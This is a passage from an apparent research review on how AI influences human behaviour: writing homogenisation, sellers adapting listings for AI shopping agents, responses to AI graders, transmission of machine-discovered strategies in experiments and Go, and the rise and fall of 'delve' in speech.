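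Designers can also use suggestions to weaken a stereotype. The University of Chicago reports an experiment in which people used an AI assistant to write evaluations of a job candidate called John or Jennifer. When the assistant's suggestions were neutral or stressed warmth, people offered Jennifer a lower salary than John. When it suggested words about analytical ability and confidence, the gap largely disappeared. Beliefs about what women are like at work are close to a social norm, and here they affected salary offers. The experiment doesn't show whether the same people would treat the next female candidate differently without the assistant.

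### Indian writers and American style

People can also pick up a style that belongs to another group. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and to email their boss asking for two weeks' leave. About half received short suggestions from GPT-4o, which always suggested pizza or sushi first for the food and Christmas first for the festival.

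The researchers scored how similar the essays were in meaning, much as Chen and colleagues did with tangram descriptions. The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Some increase was inevitable even if the writers learned nothing from the AI, because GPT-4o supplied 53% of the text in the Indians' essays and 42% in the Americans'.

Agarwal and colleagues compared essays that one group wrote with AI to essays that the other group wrote without it, to see which group was moving towards the other. The AI's suggestions brought the Indians' writing closer to the Americans' natural style (*d* = 0.22) more than they brought the Americans' writing closer to the Indians' (*d* = 0.12). The Indians also accepted about a quarter more suggested text, but that seems too little to explain an effect nearly twice as large. The exact figures are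 uncertain, however, because the analysis treats thousands of pairs of essays as independent although they come from only 118 people.

The emails are stronger evidence because they didn't mention things like biryani or Diwali that would reveal where the writer was from. A simple program could tell from an email whether the writer was Indian or American 83% of the time when the writer had no AI help, and 60% of the time when they did. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. How people ask a superior for a favour is a matter of manners, which is closer to a norm than their choice of food is. Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the convergence, because the suggestions reduced errors about equally in both groups.

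Some of the essays also lost detail. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while essays written with AI tended to mention family gatherings and warmth. The writers may still have remembered the goddess and cared about her as much as before. They were paid to take part and had good reason to accept a bland sentence, because the suggestions cut the Indians' average time per essay from 278 seconds to 180. Agarwal and colleagues did not have anyone write again without the suggestions, so their experiment doesn't show whether writers internalised them or just accepted them to save effort.

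Other experiments suggest that AI's effect on people's writing depends on how they use it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people's answers resembled AI suggestions in vocabulary, structure and sentiment, even beyond the text they copied. The resemblance was strongest when the AI offered a complete answer rather than an outline. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), heavy users of a language model wrote essays that resembled one another, and they felt that the essays were less in their own voice. Those who only asked the model for advice wrote more like people who didn't use AI.

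### When the co-writer is gone

Two experiments on creativity tested people after taking the AI away. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 college students, some of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days. While these students had ChatGPT, their ideas were more creative than the control group's. When they worked without it on the seventh day, and again about a month later, they no longer had this advantage, but their ideas remained unusually similar to one another's.

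*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports the same effect in an experiment. People who had seen strategies written by a language model kept producing more similar ideas when they had to work alone.

Saved effort can't explain similarity that persists after the help ends, so these results favour internalisation. They also suggest that people may keep a machine's habits after they lose its benefits. The evidence is slight, because the longer experiment had few students and neither experiment examined how people treat one another. In daily life, nobody approves or disapproves of an idea for a new use of a brick, but a boss may disapprove of an odd way of asking for leave.

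The same design could be used to study manners. Researchers could give a random half of an office an assistant that drafts requests in an unfamiliar style, withdraw it after two months, and collect the requests that people write unaided a month after that. A third group could read the assistant's drafts without writing with it. If only the people who had written with the assistant kept the style, that would suggest that co-writing, rather than exposure to the wording, caused the change.

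### Listings written for shopping agents

People may change what they write because an AI will read it, even if they never read anything the AI writes. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, looked for such a change in more than six million listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. About one million listings dated from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and five million from after it. Etsy gets many of its visitors through ChatGPT and was the first marketplace where people could buy without leaving ChatGPT.

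Their measure is how well a listing's text predicts an AI agent's decision about it.

1. GPT-5-mini, which stands in for a shopping agent, reads each listing and answers "select" or "pass".
2. The researchers keep equal numbers of both answers, so that a guess made without reading the listing is right half the time. That amounts to one bit of uncertainty.
3. They train a second model to predict the answer from the text. If it gives the actual answer a probability *p*, the text has supplied 1 + log₂ *p* bits.

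A text that raises the probability from 50% to 80% therefore supplies about 0.68 bits, and one that raises it to 100% supplies one bit. Listings from before ChatGPT supplied 0.645 bits on average, and later ones supplied 0.143 bits more, which is 40% of the largest possible increase. This is equivalent to the probability rising from about 78% to 86%.

The figure was flat before ChatGPT's release, jumped right after it and then declined. It rose again after October 2024, when ChatGPT gained a search function that could read current listings, and was highest in the first half of 2025, the last period in the data. The figure did not rise for art, books and music, whose buyers tend to dislike AI involvement, and it rose more than average for goods such as electronics.

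Sellers' use of ChatGPT to write listings probably doesn't explain the change. When Frey and Ethayarajh had GPT-5-mini rephrase old listings, the measure rose by only 0.018 bits. A general drift in how models process newer text is also unlikely to explain it, because official drug descriptions, which follow fixed templates, showed no change over the same period.

The idea that sellers adapted to an incentive is more plausible for the second rise, when agents could see what sellers had just written. The first jump is harder to explain, because in December 2022 ChatGPT could not browse Etsy and few sellers can have known what writing it would favour. Frey and Ethayarajh suggest that sellers tried to adapt their writing to it and gave up when they realised that it relied on old training data, but they make no causal claim. Something else could also have changed on the site at the same time.

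The incentive may be small. Among newer listings, an extra bit was associated with 82% more customer reviews, a rough proxy for sales. After the researchers adjusted for differences between sellers and for the listing's age, the figure fell to 15.5%. These two estimates imply 2% to 9% more reviews for a rise of 0.143 bits. At the lower end, a seller with fifty reviews would gain only about one more, so few sellers could have found the right wording by watching their own sales.

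Sellers might instead be imitating one another. Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite*, a summary from the researchers' business school, lists copying successful sellers among the possible motives, along with deliberate optimisation and the habit of treating AI as a proxy for human buyers. A seller who copies the style of a popular shop may never have thought about AI. This resembles the fifth step in the chain, in which a habit reaches people who never encountered the AI. The habit could also outlast the incentive that started it, since imitators wouldn't know there had been one.

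Human readers seem to have lost little so far. In a survey, people looked at old and new listings and estimated how well someone else could predict their choice from the text. The newer listings supplied 0.015 fewer bits of information, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.044 fewer to 0.014 more. Even the largest loss in that interval is less than a third of the gain for machines. But a listing could become duller to read without affecting this measure, which covers only how far the text determines people's choices.

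Nobody appears to have run the clearest test of the sellers' motives, which would be for a marketplace to block AI agents from a random set of product categories. If new listings in those categories returned to the old style, that would show sellers had been adapting to the agents. If new listings kept the new style, it would have become at least a convention.

### Being judged by an AI

Researchers can control who reads the work more easily in an experiment than in a marketplace. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs of everyday scenes. They told about half the participants that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the rest that a graduate student would. In both groups, a caption earned a one-dollar bonus if it ranked in the top 30%. Afterwards, ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption out of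 9.

| | Expected a human grader | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions in less time. Student graders gave these captions slightly higher marks, but mainly because the graders liked long captions. An extra 100 characters was associated with about one more point, so the 22 extra characters should have added about 0.22 points, but the captions gained only 0.10. At equal length, they therefore scored lower, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation depending on the grading method.

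The students still preferred the longer captions overall, so whether an employer would mind depends on what the captions are for. The students also gave pasted captions higher marks, so pasting, which often means that another program wrote the text, does not explain the lower quality either.

The bonus was the same in both groups, so money can't explain the difference. Almog and colleagues asked participants how happy a high score would make them, apart from the payment. The answers averaged 4.41 out of 5 for a human grader and 4.09 for ChatGPT. People may take more care when someone whose approval they value will read their work. If so, AI evaluation could weaken a norm of careful work by removing the person who would have been pleased or disappointed. Similarly, people in Zhang and colleagues' experiments punished less after an AI had treated them unfairly.

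Almog and colleagues kept the same evaluator throughout, so their experiment can't show whether people would go back to shorter, more careful captions for a human. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) did switch the evaluator in *AI assessment changes human behavior*. Across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, they found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect an AI to assess them.

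In the study that best separates the two explanations, 1,138 people rated how they approach tasks on a scale from 1 to 7, twice, at least four days apart. Some expected an AI both times, some expected a human both times, and some switched. Those who switched rated themselves 6.00 for analytical thinking when they expected an AI and 5.52 when they expected a human. The order made no detectable difference, so the study found no sign that people who had first presented themselves to an AI carried the analytical manner over to the human.

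In two further studies, Goergen and colleagues changed what participants believed about the AI. In one, participants wrote down why an algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected, and the effect disappeared. In the other, they wrote specifically about why it might be able to judge emotions and intuition, and they presented themselves as less analytical than they did to a human. People were adapting to what they thought the AI would rate highly, and they changed how they presented themselves when that belief changed.

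This is strong evidence that people adapt, but it covers only a single short questionnaire, which is hardly long enough to form a habit. Someone who spends ten years passing automated assessments at school and at work gets much more practice at sounding analytical. The adaptation could also change a group's makeup without changing any of its members. With a pass mark of 6, 27% of participants would have got the job only if an AI had assessed them. If such people filled a company, newcomers might well assume that colleagues are supposed to speak analytically.

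### The customer-service argument

Nield (2026), in *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn*, describes a theory that Selcen Ozturkcan and colleagues published in *AI & Society* in August 2026. They argue that customers get the best responses from service chatbots and robots by dropping their quirks and expressing themselves in ways the system can easily process. People also tend to mirror whoever they are talking to. With enough repetition, according to the theory, customers come to think of themselves in these terms, a state the paper calls "robotoid humanness".

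The paper is entirely theoretical. The first half of its argument is plausible, since anyone who has repeated "delivery problem" to a chatbot has adapted in this way. The second half resembles Gu and colleagues' account of norm leakage, and it needs evidence that people keep this manner when a person answers instead of a chatbot. The premise may also be going out of date, because customers have less reason to be concise when a system can understand rambling complaints.

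A company could test the theory by randomly assigning half of its regular customers to a chatbot and half to human staff for a year, then having staff answer everyone. Every customer would need to know that they were now talking to a person. If those who had used the chatbot wrote clipped, formulaic messages only once or twice before relaxing, they had just been adapting to the chatbot. If they still wrote that way after several conversations with the same member of staff, that would be the first real support for the theory.

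## Experiments on whether people keep and pass on what machines discover

A habit that someone picks up from a chatbot can outlast that person only if somebody else learns it from them. Researchers use transmission chains to test whether a habit can outlast the people who first acquired it. One person does a task, a second person watches and then does it, a third watches the second, and so on. Each position in the chain counts as a generation, although it lasts only minutes.

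An experimenter can put a machine near the start of the chain and people everywhere else. Later generations never meet the machine, so they can only learn its behaviour from other people or discover it themselves. Chains without a machine show how often people discover it themselves.

### A gain that faded

In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) built 1,600 chains of eight players from 177 people, who each played up to 80 rounds. In each round, players saw a map of six points joined by arrows. Following an arrow won 20 or 140 points or lost 20 or 100. Players watched the previous player's route, then had 15 seconds to choose their own route of eight moves. People planning such routes tend to stop considering any branch that starts with a big loss, even if large gains lie beyond it.

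In half the chains, the second player was an algorithm. The researchers had designed it to be about as good as a person overall but to readily explore branches starting with a big loss, which people tend to avoid.

On maps where avoiding losses was a mistake, people who came directly after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than comparable players in all-human chains. The next generation scored about 13 points more, which could be due to chance, and later generations had no detectable advantage. If each generation kept the same proportion of the gain (13/31, or 42%), about 2 points would remain two generations later.

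People copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from a human whose route had scored equally well. They didn't know which routes came from the algorithm, so a dislike of machines can't be the reason. In the all-human chains, people also copied slightly less from routes with more big losses. They seem to have rejected moves that looked like they would lose a lot, whether a human or the algorithm had made them.

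### Losing points to gain more

A later experiment had a very different result. The paper first appeared in 2025 as *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, and the final version is *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026).

Players made ten moves through a network of 12 points joined by 30 links. They lost 50 points or gained 0, 100, 200 or 400 for following a link, and could see only the links leading from their current position. The obvious strategy, taking the largest gain available on each move, could earn 2,000 points (10 × 200). Accepting at least three losses of 50 gave players access to the 400-point links and could earn them 2,650 points (7 × 400 − 3 × 50). After three moves, a player using this second strategy would be 750 points behind someone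 who had collected 200 each time, and would take the lead only on the seventh move.

The machine players were small neural networks that learned by trial and error. They practised on 1,000 game networks and found the better strategy within about five minutes, after settling on the obvious one. People in the first generation practised on six game networks. They avoided routes with three losses so strongly that their odds of taking one were about 0.3 times those of a player moving at random.

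The experiment had 1,155 participants in 30 populations. Each population had five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. All later players were human, and each went through the same steps:

1. The player practises alone on two networks.
2. The player sees the average scores of five players drawn at random from the previous generation and chooses one to learn from. The player knows that some players may be machines, but not which ones.
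3. On each of four networks, the player watches the chosen player's moves, repeats them, and then tries the network alone.
4. The player solves four new networks alone, and the next generation can learn from the recordings.

In the all-human populations, only one of the 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others then learned it. In all 15 populations that had started with machines, the strategy reached people in the second generation. In nine of them, some people in every later generation still used it.

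People in the populations with machines also earned more than people in all-human populations. The difference was about 405 points per network in the second generation, which could learn from the machines directly, and about 229 points (95% confidence interval 72 to 407) in the fifth.

Three generations of people separated the fifth generation from the machines. This is strong evidence that a habit can reach people who never met the machine, which is the fifth step in the chain of influence. Every network was new to them, so people had learned a general rule rather than a particular route. In each generation after the first, about 30% to 50% of people in the populations with machines wrote that they had deliberately accepted losses, although they knew the next generation would not see their notes.

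However, Brinkmann and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the nine populations as "permanently preserving" the strategy. They classified populations by their best players' scores, so a population could qualify even if most of its members never used the strategy. The strategy scored up to 650 points more than the obvious approach, so an average gain of 229 points suggests that roughly a third of the last generation used it.

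Five generations is also a short time. All 15 populations had the strategy in the second generation, but only nine still had it in the fifth. On average, about one in six of the populations that still had it lost it with each new generation. If that rate continued, only one or two of the 15 would have it ten generations later. The strategy might last longer if most of the losses happened early, in populations where few people had learned it.

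### Recognising a better strategy

Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to change human culture. First, the discovery must be hard for people to make themselves, or the machine adds nothing. Second, people must be able to see that it is better than what they already do. Third, they must be able both to learn it and to pass it on, since someone can master a skill without being able to teach it.

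Learners in the experiment could tell from the scores who had succeeded, and about 87% chose the highest scorer available to them. In the second generation, 90% chose a machine, compared with the 37.5% expected by chance.

How learners choose whom to watch can determine whether a strategy survives. Suppose half of the people who watch an expert master the strategy. If learners choose at random, the share of experts halves every generation, from three in eight at the start to about 2% in the fifth generation. If every learner finds an expert to watch, half of each new generation masters the strategy.

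In the simulation in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, machines likewise made no lasting difference when simulated people learned from a random member of the previous generation. In simulations in the paper's final version, noisy scores also made a strategy that was hard to pass on more likely to disappear. People can therefore lose a valuable discovery because they don't notice its value.

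The experiment made the strategy's value unusually easy to see because the researchers excluded the 9% of networks where the obvious approach would have beaten a simple loss-seeking one. A new medical treatment or a new way to run a meeting rarely has such a reliable advantage, so people may need to see many cases before they recognise that it is better.

In the 2022 experiment, players saw only one predecessor, so they could not compare scores and choose whom to copy. This may explain why the algorithm's influence faded. But that experiment also had only one machine per chain, a smaller advantage to pass on and much less time to study each solution. Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered.

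### Learning it and passing it on

People can use some machine discoveries without being able to learn them. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can. Scientists use its predictions, but so far they have not gained new intuitions from them. If they lost access to the program, they could no longer predict protein shapes as well.

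In pilot experiments, the researchers struggled to find a strategy of the right difficulty. People discovered simple strategies without help, while strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves were too hard for them to learn and pass on. There may therefore be only a narrow range of discoveries that people would not make without a machine but could still learn and pass on.

Experts can grasp some very difficult ideas. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for new chess ideas in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. They looked for patterns in its internal calculations that could explain why it chose one plan over another. They kept only the patterns they could teach to an earlier version of the program that didn't already know them, which removed 97.6% of the candidates.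 They then removed about a quarter of the rest because these weren't distinctive enough of AlphaZero's play.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, attempted puzzles based on some of the remaining ideas. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles. Between them they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Their results improved on eight of the 13 ideas and got worse on two.

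In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The detour weakened the opponent's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. As with the three losses in the network task, the benefit came several moves after the odd-looking choice.

The experiment had no comparison group, so the grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues also did not test whether the grandmasters could teach the ideas to anyone else. Teaching them might be difficult, because even the researchers struggled to put them into words. If pupils had to study AlphaZero's puzzles instead, every new generation of players would depend on the machine's examples, even if they could then play without its help.

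In the network experiment, teaching was easy because a recording of ten moves showed the whole strategy, but a group could still lose it by chance. If each learner who watches an expert has a 30% chance of mastering a strategy, the chance that none of eight learners does is about 6% (0.7^8). For 30 learners, it is about 1 in 44,000. A discovery that reaches millions of people through a popular AI service is therefore less likely to disappear by chance than one that reaches a single small group.

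Thomas Eisenmann, one of the researchers, argues in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026) that machine discoveries can help people develop new skills if people can understand the discoveries. The experiment supports this for a strategy that people could learn in about 14 minutes. The example of AlphaFold suggests that many valuable discoveries will be harder to learn.

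### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have been learning from machines for much longer than participants in a laboratory. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, a program that plays better than any person, to judge each move:

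Quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's best move − chance of winning after the player's move)

with both chances in per cent. For example, if KataGo's move would give a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gives 49%, the player's move scores 97.

Average move quality changed little from 1950 to 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and then rose sharply. Players also began to depart from previously recorded sequences earlier in the game. Other things being equal, the move that made a game's sequence new was on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves before superhuman programs appeared, and about 0.1 points worse afterwards.

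Players did not improve only by memorising whole sequences from the programs' games. About 40% of their moves matched KataGo's choice, but the quality of the other 60% rose too. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, even though 99% of games were already unique by move 21. Players could still have memorised useful patterns, or moves that a program rated almost as highly as its first choice.

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) finds a smaller effect over a longer period. It examines the first two moves of 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its level before AlphaGo, and no major new families of openings appeared. In the early 1930s, by contrast, young professionals introduced a wave of radically new openings, most of which later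 disappeared.

The two studies are compatible, because a player can start a game in a familiar way and still play the twentieth move differently. Beheim compares each period's openings with those of the period before, so the measured pace of change would fall if players had adopted new openings and kept them. The slowdown after 2018 therefore does not mean that players gave up what they had learned.

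The machines may have found little to improve in the first few moves. Later programs, trained without any human games, still played many of the openings that people already preferred.

Go players still train with these programs, so their history shows that experts can learn from machines over several years, but not whether the improvement would last without the programs. The network experiment tested this directly, though only over a few short generations.

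### From strategies to norms

Levin Brinkmann told Vice, for *AI Inventing Its Own Culture, Passing It On to Humans, Sociologists Find*, that the 2022 experiment could reveal little about how norms form. It concerned innovations whose performance people can measure. So did the later experiment, where a player who accepted three losses could earn 2,650 points whatever anyone else did, whereas a norm often benefits people only because others follow it.

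A new norm is harder to introduce when it works only among people who share it. Suppose there are two ways to apologise, and each works only with people who also use it. A successful apology is worth 1 in the old way and 1.5 in the new way. If a share *p* of people use the new way, it is worth 1.5*p* on average and the old way is worth 1 − *p*, so the new way does better only when more than 40% of people use it. Below that share, anyone who copies the most successful person they know will copy someone who apologises in the old way. The same copying that preserved the machines' strategy would therefore eliminate a better norm that too few people had adopted.

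A new norm can also drift back towards what comes naturally to people. Brinkmann and colleagues cite older experiments in which stories, drawings and norms were passed along chains of people and ended up much the same regardless of how they started. In one, the experimenters' accomplices gave implausible estimates, but their influence soon disappeared as new people joined. "What would put this right?" could similarly turn into "Sorry, can I help?" after a few people had passed it on.

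In other ways, norms should be easier to pass on than strategies. To change a norm, a machine only has to make one workable custom more common than the others, and it doesn't have to discover anything people couldn't have thought of. Almost anyone can learn a five-word question after hearing it once or twice, and they pass it on whenever they use it.

Once a norm is common, people also correct those who forget it. Someone who leaves out an expected apology, for example, may be criticized for it the same day. Newcomers would then learn from other people's reactions as well as from their example, so an established norm might pass to a new generation more often than the strategy did. Players who went back to the obvious strategy earned fewer points, but none of these chain experiments let players correct one another, so this remains untested.

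Strategies and norms overlap. Go players choose some moves because they are popular, even after accounting for how well the moves perform. Beheim describes a move that had become increasingly popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised it, and it soon vanished from professional play.

People may also reject a successful strategy because they disapprove of it. Brinkmann and colleagues note that people sometimes leave an option unexplored for ethical or social reasons. If a program discovered that insincere apologies won back the most customers, a company's staff might refuse to write them even if the company could measure the benefit exactly.

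## Evidence from everyday speech and writing since ChatGPT

Outside the laboratory, people can pick up a habit from a machine, pass it on, make fun of it and drop it. The best-documented case is the rise and fall of "delve", a word that early ChatGPT used often.

Writing is poor evidence that people have adopted an AI system's words, because a writer can paste them in or accept a suggestion. Nobody can do that in unrehearsed conversation, so a speaker who says "delve" there already has the word in their vocabulary.

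### Finding unscripted talk

Yakura and colleagues, who also built the hub model of one source with many listeners, searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses especially often. The July 2026 version of their paper starts from about 1.4 million English-language episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. They kept episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking, then used a program to select unscripted talk by its sound. They had trained the program on 399 episodes that three people had rated for hesitations, repetitions and filler words, and it was right about 90% of the time. This left 824,634 episodes, containing 737,083 hours of talk.

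The researchers transcribed every episode with the same software, since a change of software can look like a change in speech. In YouTube's own transcripts, for example, "um" suddenly became more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube had started to transcribe it. The researchers also removed false matches, such as mentions of Taylor Swift counted as uses of "swift".

The program checked only the middle of each episode, but the word counts appear to cover all of it. A host could read out an introduction drafted with ChatGPT ("Today we delve into the history of salt"), then chat freely for an hour, and the episode would still pass. Counting only the words in the middle would show how much this affects the results.

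To find the words ChatGPT tends to add, Yakura and colleagues had three early models edit thousands of scientific abstracts, with requests such as "Please polish this text". They then compared how many abstracts contained each word before and after editing, and "delve" ranked first. In one set of abstracts, GPT-3.5, the model most users had during ChatGPT's first 18 months, multiplied the odds that an abstract contained the word by about 380. If 0.1% of abstracts had contained "delve" before editing, about 28% would contain it afterwards.

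### How often people would have said "delve" anyway

Yakura and colleagues used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected words, to estimate how often "delve" would have been used if ChatGPT had not been released. Simply comparing the word's use before and after the release could mislead, because words become more or less common for many reasons.

1. For each month, starting six years before the release, calculate the share of episodes that contain "delve".
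2. List possible comparison words. Leave out the 20 closest to "delve" in meaning, since people who say "delve" more may say "explore" less. Leave out words that ChatGPT clearly favours or avoids.
3. From the remaining words, take the 100 whose use before the release was most like that of "delve".
4. Find the mix of these words that follows "delve" most closely up to the release. For science and technology podcasts, the mix was 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma", 11% "Mars" and small amounts of six other words.
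5. Keep the mix fixed and follow it after the release. This gives the estimate for "delve" in a world without ChatGPT.
6. Repeat the procedure with each of the 100 comparison words in place of "delve", to see how large a gap appears by chance.

The mix looks odd because the procedure matches words by how their use changed over time, not by meaning. The gap between "delve" and its mix after the release, relative to the gap before it, was larger than for any of the 100 comparison words. The p-value is therefore 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest this test can produce.

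| Podcasts | "Delve" compared with its synthetic control, 13–18 months after release | The same, November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22% to +63%) | −15% (−35% to +8%) |
| Education | +32% (−5% to +75%) | −11% (−40% to +31%) |
| Business | +31% (0% to +67%) | −30% (−50% to +3%) |
| General sample | +9% (−15% to +32%) | −35% (−57% to −7%) |
| Sports | −7% (−40% to +41%) | −38% (−68% to +13%) |

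The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The rise is clear in science and technology, where speakers probably read ChatGPT's prose early and often. A rise is likely in business and education. There may have been no rise in the general sample, and sports podcasts show no sign of one.

"Dose" is a questionable comparison word to include in the synthetic control, because people talked about vaccine doses a lot in 2021. If they said the word less afterwards, the synthetic control would fall and the rise in "delve" would look too large. However, the unadjusted rate of "delve" in science and technology podcasts also rose by about half, so the comparison words can't have created most of the effect. Leaving out the ten podcasts that used "delve" most barely changed the result.

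### The pattern over 3,535 words

A single word could become more common by chance, so Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis for 3,535 word stems, each of which groups forms such as "delve", "delves" and "delving". For each stem, they estimated how much its growth sped up or slowed down when ChatGPT was released, relative to its own synthetic control.

The more ChatGPT favoured a word, the more its spoken use tended to speed up. Among the 36 words it favoured most, 28 sped up and 8 slowed down. The change was statistically credible for 13 of the 28 and 2 of the 8. The average change would make these 36 words about 11% more common after 18 months than they would otherwise have been. The figure is about 5% for the top tenth of words and 1% for the whole list. Yakura and colleagues also report that the typical top word peaked about 50% above its synthetic control, but that figure takes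 each word at its highest point.

Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech. People who say "delve" more often must use other words less often, but that decline was probably spread across many ordinary alternatives.

Yakura and colleagues treated each of 28 earlier months as ChatGPT's release date and found no acceleration in the use of its favoured words at any of those dates. If ChatGPT had picked up a fashion already growing among people, use of these words should have started to accelerate before the release. Something else in late 2022 could still have caused the change, but it would have had to promote the same words that ChatGPT promotes. The pandemic and the boom in machine learning also changed people's vocabulary in these years, but through words obviously connected to those events, such as "vaccine" and "gpu".

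The podcast data don't show how speakers picked up the words. A biologist might have learned "delve" from ChatGPT, from a colleague's AI-polished paper or from another podcast, and the word count would be the same in each case. The last two routes would be more relevant to how norms spread.

### The fall of "delve"

Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then dropped. By the winter of 2025–26, all five estimates in the table were below zero, though only the one for the general sample was clearly so. It is safe to say that the rise had vanished, but less certain that people were using the word less than they would have without ChatGPT. The synthetic control was by then more than three years past the data it was fitted to, and the use of "Mars" and "trauma" also changes for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

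The words "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" were still more common in speech than their synthetic controls when the data ended. A full account has to explain why these words kept their gains and "delve" did not.

Yakura and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall. People may have started to avoid "delve" after newspapers and social media made it famous as a sign of AI. The models also changed, as this table shows. The last column is again based on the assumption that one original abstract in a thousand contains the word.

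| Model | Factor by which editing multiplied the odds of "delve" | Share of edited abstracts with "delve" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 380 | 28% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100 | 9% |
| GPT-4o (free from May 2024) | 40 | 4% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0.7 | 0.07% |

The timing suggests that avoidance came first. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) found that "delve" became much rarer in the abstracts of scientific preprints soon after people pointed out, in early 2024, that ChatGPT favoured it. GPT-4o had not yet been released, and it still used the word far more than scientists did. Authors who pasted in its output unchanged would have kept "delve" well above its old level. Geng and Trotta conclude that some authors were choosing among the model's outputs or editing them. Use of "significant", which ChatGPT also favours but people don't find suspicious, kept rising.

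GPT-5 could account for some of the later fall, since it removes "delve" slightly more often than it adds it. But a change in the models doesn't seem enough to explain the fall in speech if use really dropped below the baseline. People who encountered the word less often would probably return to their old habits. To use it less than they did before ChatGPT, they would need a reason to avoid it. In sports podcasts, "delve" fell without having risen first, which would make sense if speakers who had never copied ChatGPT dropped the word so as not to sound like it. The interval for sports runs from −68% to +13%, however, so this is only weak evidence.

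Tracing a word's spread to its source has also become harder since 2024. For about 18 months, most people who used a chatbot used the same model, with the same odd word choices. They now use many models from several companies, so a word that spreads today may have no single source.

The avoidance of AI-sounding words can hurt people who never used AI. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) describes "delve" as a convenient marker of AI-sounding English. It also quotes a 2024 *Guardian* article that said the word was much more common on the African web than elsewhere. If that is right, a Nigerian applicant who has written "delve" since school could now lose a job to someone who avoids the word.

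### What a short chat does to a person's vocabulary

Podcasts show a change in a population's speech, but not how talking to a chatbot affects an individual. To study this, Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment in which 496 people played a guessing game with a chatbot built on GPT-4o.

In each of 12 rounds, the player saw six pictures and asked questions to work out which one the chatbot had been given. The researchers had chosen nine pairs of everyday synonyms for each player, such as "cup" and "mug" or "fix" and "repair". The chatbot always used the same randomly chosen word from each pair. After each guess, the player described the right picture aloud. Players then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles before describing new pictures with no chatbot present.

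| | The AI's word | The other word |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken descriptions during the game | 61% | 17% |
| Spoken descriptions of new pictures, after the puzzles | 58% | 23% |
| Choice of the better label for a picture | 63% | 37% |

Only 15 players (3%) noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. Each player encountered a randomly assigned word, so the players' earlier preferences can't explain the difference.

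Yakura and colleagues interpret the result as entrenchment, the strengthening of a word through repeated exposure, which makes it easier to recall later. The new pictures and the puzzles rule out simple echoing of the last sentence. But the final descriptions came only minutes after the game, and a word can stay easy to recall for that long without any lasting change. Players also believed they were describing the new pictures for a future player of the same game, which gave them some reason to keep to its vocabulary. When they only chose the label they preferred, the gap between the two words was smaller (26 points against 35). A much better test of entrenchment would be to call the players back a week later for an unrelated task.

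The experiment had no human partner for comparison, but Yakura and colleagues describe the effect as similar in size to those in studies of two people talking. A chatbot may therefore be no better than another person at changing someone's vocabulary, but it talks to far more people.

### Conference talks and a smaller set of podcasts

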